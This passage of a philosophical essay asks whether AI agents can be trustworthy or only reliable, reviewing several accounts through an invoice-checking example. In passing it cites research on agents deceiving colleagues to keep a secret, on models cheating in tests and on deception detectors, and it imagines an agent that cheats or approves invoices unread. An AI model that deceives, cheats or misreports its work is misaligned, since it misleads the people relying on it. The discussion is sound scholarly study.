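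That is better evidence, because competitors in the contest had no reason to behave as the theory predicts. But the program tested a reduced version of the theory. In the underlying logic, an agent that is capable of an action and intends it will perform it, so the program merged capability and intention into a single question, whether the competitor would answer. It could not distinguish a competitor that was unwilling to reply from one that was unable to. Persistence hardly mattered either, because the whole task was to give one opinion.

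Neither experiment supports multiplication in particular. Hübner and colleagues' program took the minimum, and the three trustors in the earlier simulation differed in what they knew about the trustees. X could test multiplication more directly by recording its figures for the four parts before each job, then whether the job succeeded. If jobs with a product of about 0.46 succeed about 46% of the time, multiplying is good enough for the agents X deals with. If they succeed closer to 60%, the parts probably overlap, and X has been turning down work that it should have delegated.

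## Whether an artificial agent can be trustworthy or only reliable

Many philosophers would deny that X *trusts* Y, even if X's records show that its degrees of trust match how often jobs succeed. They would say that X has only learned when to rely on Y, as a sailor learns when to rely on a forecast. In their view, trust requires a trustee with feelings or moral standing, and a machine has neither.

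### The case for speaking only of reliance

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that AI can be relied on but not trusted, by comparing three kinds of theory. Rational accounts treat trust as a well-founded expectation that the trustee will perform. Affective accounts add that the trustee acts from some feeling towards the trustor, such as goodwill. Normative accounts add that the trustor can hold the trustee responsible. Ryan argues that AI fails the affective and normative accounts because it has no emotive states and cannot bear responsibility. It meets every requirement of the rational account, but Ryan argues that this account describes reliance rather than trust.

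The argument needs three premises: machines have no emotive states, nobody can hold them responsible, and reliance based on good evidence never amounts to trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone could accept the first two, because they require a trustee to have a stable intention but not feelings, and their definition doesn't mention blame. Their disagreement with Ryan therefore depends mainly on the third. If Ryan is right, X should stop using the word "trust" but can keep its judgements about Y's willingness and persistence. To undermine those judgements, a critic has to show that Y has no intentions, which is a separate claim.

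Ryan also objects on practical grounds that calling AI trustworthy undermines the value of trust between people, encourages them to see machines as human, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use the machines. *Keep Trusting* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who sat on the expert group behind the European Commission's guidelines for trustworthy AI, as calling the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense", since only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) reports that he also complained that companies had too much influence on the guidelines and would use the phrase for "ethics washing". The potential for harm and misuse is a good reason to be careful with the phrase in public, but it doesn't make the description false.

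Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, doubts that anyone has a decisive argument for limiting trust to full agents. On C. Thi Nguyen's rival account, to trust something is to rely on it without questioning whether it will come through, so a climber can trust a rope. In a well-known example, the people of Königsberg relied on Immanuel Kant's punctual daily walk. If trust requires goodwill or a commitment, they merely relied on him, but on Nguyen's account they trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear.

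Betrayal seems to support the narrower accounts, since a rope can't betray anyone. Viehoff replies that "betrayal" is too strong for many failures between people, such as a student missing an online office hour. Such failures all involve the sudden reversal of an expectation, which a violinist also experiences when a bow fails during a concert.

The narrower accounts also have a drawback that their defenders tend to overlook. If X can trust only full agents, it can also distrust only full agents. So if X has to use a Y that is not a full agent, and keeps checking it, X has no natural word for its attitude to Y.

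### Durante's four replies

*What Is the Model of Trust for Multi-agent Systems?* discusses four qualities that critics say a machine lacks. The first is autonomy, which critics consider necessary because a trustee must be able to choose between alternatives, while a program seems only to follow its rules. Durante replies that software looks more or less autonomous depending on how closely one can examine it. A user who sees only its behaviour finds an agent that learns and adapts, while someone who reads the code may find fixed rules. He also borrows Floridi's test, which counts an agent as free if it could have acted differently had it chosen differently.

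This reply succeeds only in part. It shows that X is uncertain about what Y will do, but X is also uncertain about how a coin will land, and a coin makes no choice. The reply also implies that Y would lose its autonomy as soon as X obtained the code, even though Y hadn't changed. There is a better answer if Y is a BDI agent. X could learn from the code where Y stores its intentions and how it selects them, but explaining how Y chooses doesn't show that Y makes no choice.

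The critics also say that a machine cannot repent, or even notice that the trustor disapproves. Durante accepts that this matters for forgiveness, but argues that repentance amounts to a public admission of failure. A trusted third party can produce the same effect by recording an agent's failures and making them known.

Such a record would help Y's next client, but it doesn't replace repentance. Somebody else keeps it, so Y has admitted nothing, and it gives no sign that Y will do better. A person who repents at least claims to have changed. X would learn more from evidence that Y's owner had found and fixed the fault, even if nobody felt remorse.

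Durante proposes to define a sanction as a loss, without mentioning fear. With each betrayal, the agent loses some of its chances to act, until it can't act at all. This describes how a market removes a bad agent after it has done damage, whereas fear can prevent the damage.

But an agent can anticipate a loss without feeling afraid. In the earlier calculation of when future business keeps Y honest, Y compared what it would save by cheating with what it expected to lose. If X adds a fine $F$ for cheating that it detects, honest work pays better when

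$$d\left(v\cdot\frac{r}{1-r} + F\right) > s$$

With a profit $v$ of 10 a night, a 90% chance $r$ of further work, a saving $s$ of 30 from cheating and a detection rate $d$ of 0.1, Y would cheat if there were no fine, but not if the fine were above 210. Durante's conclusion therefore holds for an agent that considers costs when it plans. With a language-model agent, the fine falls on the operator, and it can deter Y only through what the operator then does to Y.

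Durante's answer about bodies is the most convincing. He argues that people came to treat physical presence as a guarantee that a relation was genuine because it made them feel in control. In his view, trust never required it. Merchants have long traded by letter with partners they never met. A body does have one practical advantage, since its owner can't exchange it for another. After a bad night, Y's owner could offer the same program under a new name, with no failures on record and no fines to pay.

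None of the four replies shows that a machine can bear responsibility, which is the question Ryan's argument depends on. On this question Durante defers to Floridi's case for treating artificial agents as moral agents, which he finds largely persuasive but doesn't set out.

### "Boringly predictable" agents

Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf, whom Durante quotes at length, focus more on what developers should build than on whether people can trust software. They want artificial agents to be "boringly predictable". People change slowly, but a program can modify itself several times during a single conversation, and its behaviour can change abruptly. They conclude that developers have a duty to the public to restrict self-modifying code and limit the use of neural networks, except perhaps in computer games. They also say that people should not trust systems whose decision-making is hidden.

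Most current agents would fail this standard, since a language model is a large neural network that even its developers can't read like ordinary code.

Durante agrees that predictability makes expectations more stable, but he objects to treating it as an absolute value. Trust needs some risk, and if X could predict everything Y does, X would have certainty and would merely be relying on Y.

This is a sound point about the word "trust", but it is no reason to make Y less predictable. X wants its payments protected, and it would be even better if X could get that without trusting anyone. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf are concerned with trustworthiness, and Y could be fully trustworthy even if X knew so much about Y that trust was no longer necessary.

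Durante's better argument is that agents in a multi-agent system keep adapting to one another. Suppose Y always approves an invoice that is less than 10% above the order. X can predict this, but so can a dishonest supplier, who overcharges by 9%. On 50 invoices that should have been for $1,000 each, X loses $4,500, even though Y behaved exactly as expected. X needs Y to be predictable about some things, such as keeping bank details secret, and flexible about how it looks for fraud.

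### Obligations without goodwill

Several philosophers have tried to explain how a machine could be trustworthy without human motives. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, argue that it makes sense to ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and that it would still make sense if we discovered that cars have no goodwill or character. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. On their account, a machine's obligations come from its functions, which can be of two kinds.

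A *design function* comes from what the designer intended, while an *etiological function* comes from a history of success that helps explain why things of that kind still exist. Hearts, for example, have the etiological function of pumping blood because earlier hearts did so and this benefited their owners. If the two functions conflict, the etiological one takes priority. Simion and Kelp describe a cancer-diagnosis program whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It does everything its designer intended, but it isn't trustworthy, because recognising tumours is part of the reason such programs exist.

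This gives X a standard that Y's owner can't change by rewriting Y's instructions. If the owner tells Y to skim as many invoices as possible, Y is still obliged to find errors, because that is what invoice checkers are for.

This account keeps competence, since a machine that can't do the job can't fulfil its obligations. It merges willingness and persistence into a single disposition and drops motivation. In principle this loses nothing, because if Y would sell the bank details as soon as X stopped looking, its disposition to fulfil its obligations is already weak. But X can't observe a disposition directly, and Y's motive was X's main guide to what Y would do in situations unlike any so far.

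*Beyond the algorithm* praises Simion and Kelp for separating trustworthiness from reliability while allowing that goodwill can strengthen trustworthiness. Their account is less convincing about harm to third parties. It says that AI should be safe and just insofar as this is part of the kind of functioning that keeps it in existence. If invoice checkers have survived because they save their clients money, it isn't clear why they would be obliged to protect a supplier's data. And if people keep using general-purpose agents partly because the agents flatter them, flattery might count as one of the agents' functions, unless Simion and Kelp can show that it doesn't benefit users in the relevant way.

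### Institutions and developers

In *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Purves, Sturm and Madock argue that earlier accounts either restrict trustworthiness to full moral agents, which makes "trustworthy AI" nonsense, or apply to AI but reduce trustworthiness to reliability. They try to avoid both problems by modelling trustworthy AI on trustworthy institutions. They treat an AI system as a complex system spread across the organisation that uses it. On their account, the system is trustworthy if it is competent at its task, responds to the morally important facts, and publicly provides evidence of both.

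The account covers only systems that inform decisions about whether someone qualifies for a benefit or a harm. It would not cover a system that checks an invoice's arithmetic, but it would probably cover one that advises X on whether to blacklist a self-employed supplier.

Here, responsiveness replaces willingness, and people as well as software can provide it. If Y is about to blacklist a supplier because of an old address and a clerk notices and overrules it, the clerk's attention helps make the system trustworthy. The three conditions don't include persistence, so X would have to ask separately what happens when the clerk leaves. As long as the institution responds to the right facts, its motive doesn't matter, even if it is fear of lawsuits.

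The requirement to provide evidence is unusual because it makes evidence of trustworthiness part of trustworthiness itself. A Y that does excellent work in secret would not count as trustworthy. That seems wrong for a contractor, but more reasonable for an institution with power over people who need to challenge its decisions.

In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) base justified trust on competence and alignment. Alignment covers how the interests, values and incentives of the assistant, its developer and its user relate to each other, including where they may compete. A user therefore needs evidence about the developer as well as the assistant. Manzini and colleagues call for this evidence at three levels: the assistant's design, the developer's organisational practices, and third-party oversight.

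In their account, alignment covers most of what the four-part account calls willingness and motivation, and part of it belongs to the developer. Persistence is not treated separately. Considering the developer too is better than examining Y alone, because Y's conduct depends on decisions that X never sees. But the evidence is hard to get. According to PromptRiskDB, an online collection of AI risks, developers know far more than users about what an assistant optimises for and what safety checks it has had. X also can't infer much about Y from the developer's good intentions, since models from the same developer differed widely in Gray Swan's tests of cheating.

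Ryan could cite this account as support, since it puts responsibility back on the developer. Viehoff considers a phone owner who feels betrayed by the engineer when the phone fails, and concludes that the owner had trusted the engineer, not the phone. Similarly, X may trust Y's developer and merely rely on Y. Manzini and colleagues' advice about evidence would be just as useful if X described the relation that way.

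### Trust that people don't choose

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, whom Viehoff also lists among those who extend trust beyond full agents, questions the idea that people weigh the evidence and then decide whether to trust. In his view, trust is often present in social relations before anyone thinks about it. Trust between people presupposes that they can use language to make promises, that both are free, and that they stand in some social relation. A robot doesn't really meet the first two conditions, but it may appear to, and people may then treat it as something like another person. Coeckelbergh calls the result "virtual trust" or "quasi-trust". He expects it to vary between cultures, depending on how far robots are already part of social life.

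On this account, willingness, persistence and motivation can all be matters of appearance. This may accurately describe how people come to trust robots, but it doesn't establish when they would be right to. A swindler's robot could appear just as friendly and free as an honest person's. Coeckelbergh says that he has not discussed in detail the conditions under which people can trust robots.

His account also has some relevance for software trustors, because social appearances can affect them too. In experiments by Buyl and his co-authors, a friendly conversation made language models easier to persuade.

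### Agents that produce knowledge

In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) apply a similar approach to agents that pursue knowledge on their own and affect what others believe, for example by running experiments or writing news. They ask for competence, *falsifiability*, and behaviour that matches the virtues of a good human inquirer, such as truthfulness and admitting the limits of one's knowledge. They argue that an agent that reliably behaves this way serves the same purpose as a virtuous person, whatever its internal states.

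Falsifiability means that an agent presents its claims so that others can prove them wrong. Suppose Y rejects an invoice for 60 chairs because the delivery note lists only 40. Y should say so, and add that a second note for the other 20 would change its conclusion. X can then check the decision without knowing anything about Y's motives. This works best for single decisions, since X still wouldn't know whether Y had also copied the bank details.

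Marchal and colleagues do not entirely succeed in leaving motives out. They observe that current agents pursue accuracy mostly as a means to something else, such as a reward, and that agents working together may learn that deceiving others or withholding information is the best way to reach their goals. They propose rewarding agents for finding the truth together and penalising an agent that succeeds by misleading another. In terms of the four-part account, they are trying to give agents a better motive, or at least a disposition with the same effects.

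They also hold that institutions partly confer trustworthiness, as peer review does for scientists. One of their proposals is that agents carry secure credentials identifying their owner, model version and main training data. X could then connect Y with its past failures even if Y reappeared under a new name, provided that the issuer was honest.

### Do language models have beliefs and intentions?

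An agent without feelings or responsibility might still have intentions. If it has none, it has no willingness for X to estimate. Researchers disagree about whether psychological terms apply to language models and about what evidence would show that they do.

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, urge researchers to be careful with such terms. To deceive someone, for example, an agent must give false information while privately keeping an accurate representation of the facts. If an experiment can't establish both, researchers should hesitate to call the result deception. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* discusses Daniel Dennett's example of a chess program, whose next move is often easier to predict by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen than by studying its circuits. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. The paper accepts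 that the stance is useful, but denies that this is evidence of real intentions.

*Trilemma*, in which agents misled colleagues to keep a secret, responds to such criticism in an appendix. Taraz and colleagues say that an observer who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a run can forecast the second half far better than one who does not. They make no claim about mental states and define deception by behaviour, without reference to intent. The two sides are therefore closer than they seem, since the critics mainly object to treating a psychological label as proof of a mental state.

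Disagreement remains about whether showing that a system has a belief takes more than successfully predicting its behavior. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) follows Dennett in holding that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief predicts what the system does. If that is right, no evidence beyond successful prediction is needed.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested how well such predictions work. They gave models cases with an unknown yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease or whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf. They asked 16 different questions about each case. Some asked for a probability, and others for a decision or a bet. If a model has something like a belief, a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 should be enough to link its answers.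 For a yes-or-no decision $a_j$, they assumed that

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j = 1 \mid z) = \alpha_j + \beta_j \operatorname{logit}(z)$$

where $\operatorname{logit}(z) = \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$, and $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants for each question. Let $z$ be Y's degree of belief that an invoice is forged, and let the decision be whether to hold the payment. With $\alpha = -2.2$ and $\beta = 2$, Y holds it about 10% of the time when $z$ is 0.5, half the time when $z$ is 0.75, and about 90% of the time when $z$ is 0.9.

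Smolin and Wilder estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put between 80% and 95% of comparable pairs of answers in the right order, where guessing would get half. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. Using two hidden numbers instead of one did not detectably improve them.

This is good evidence that "belief" is a useful term for describing capable models, at least in problems of this kind. It doesn't show the same for "intention", which matters more for willingness and persistence. X could try a similar test by inferring from the first 100 invoices what Y is trying to do, then predicting how Y will act when the archive fails. Y should look for the invoices elsewhere if it is trying to protect X's payments, but may approve them unread if it is only trying to finish the task.

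Any such finding may apply only to a particular run. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's beliefs change considerably as it reasons, so the same model can hold different beliefs in separate runs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that a change of context easily alters a model's beliefs, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. X therefore shouldn't assume that Y's intentions will persist when its operator gives it new instructions.

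Successful prediction also would not answer Ryan's point about responsibility. People can predict a chess program's moves very well by attributing desires to it, but nobody can hold the program to account for those moves. Even if Y intends to check the invoices, X will still have to claim compensation from Y's owner if Y carelessly loses X's money.
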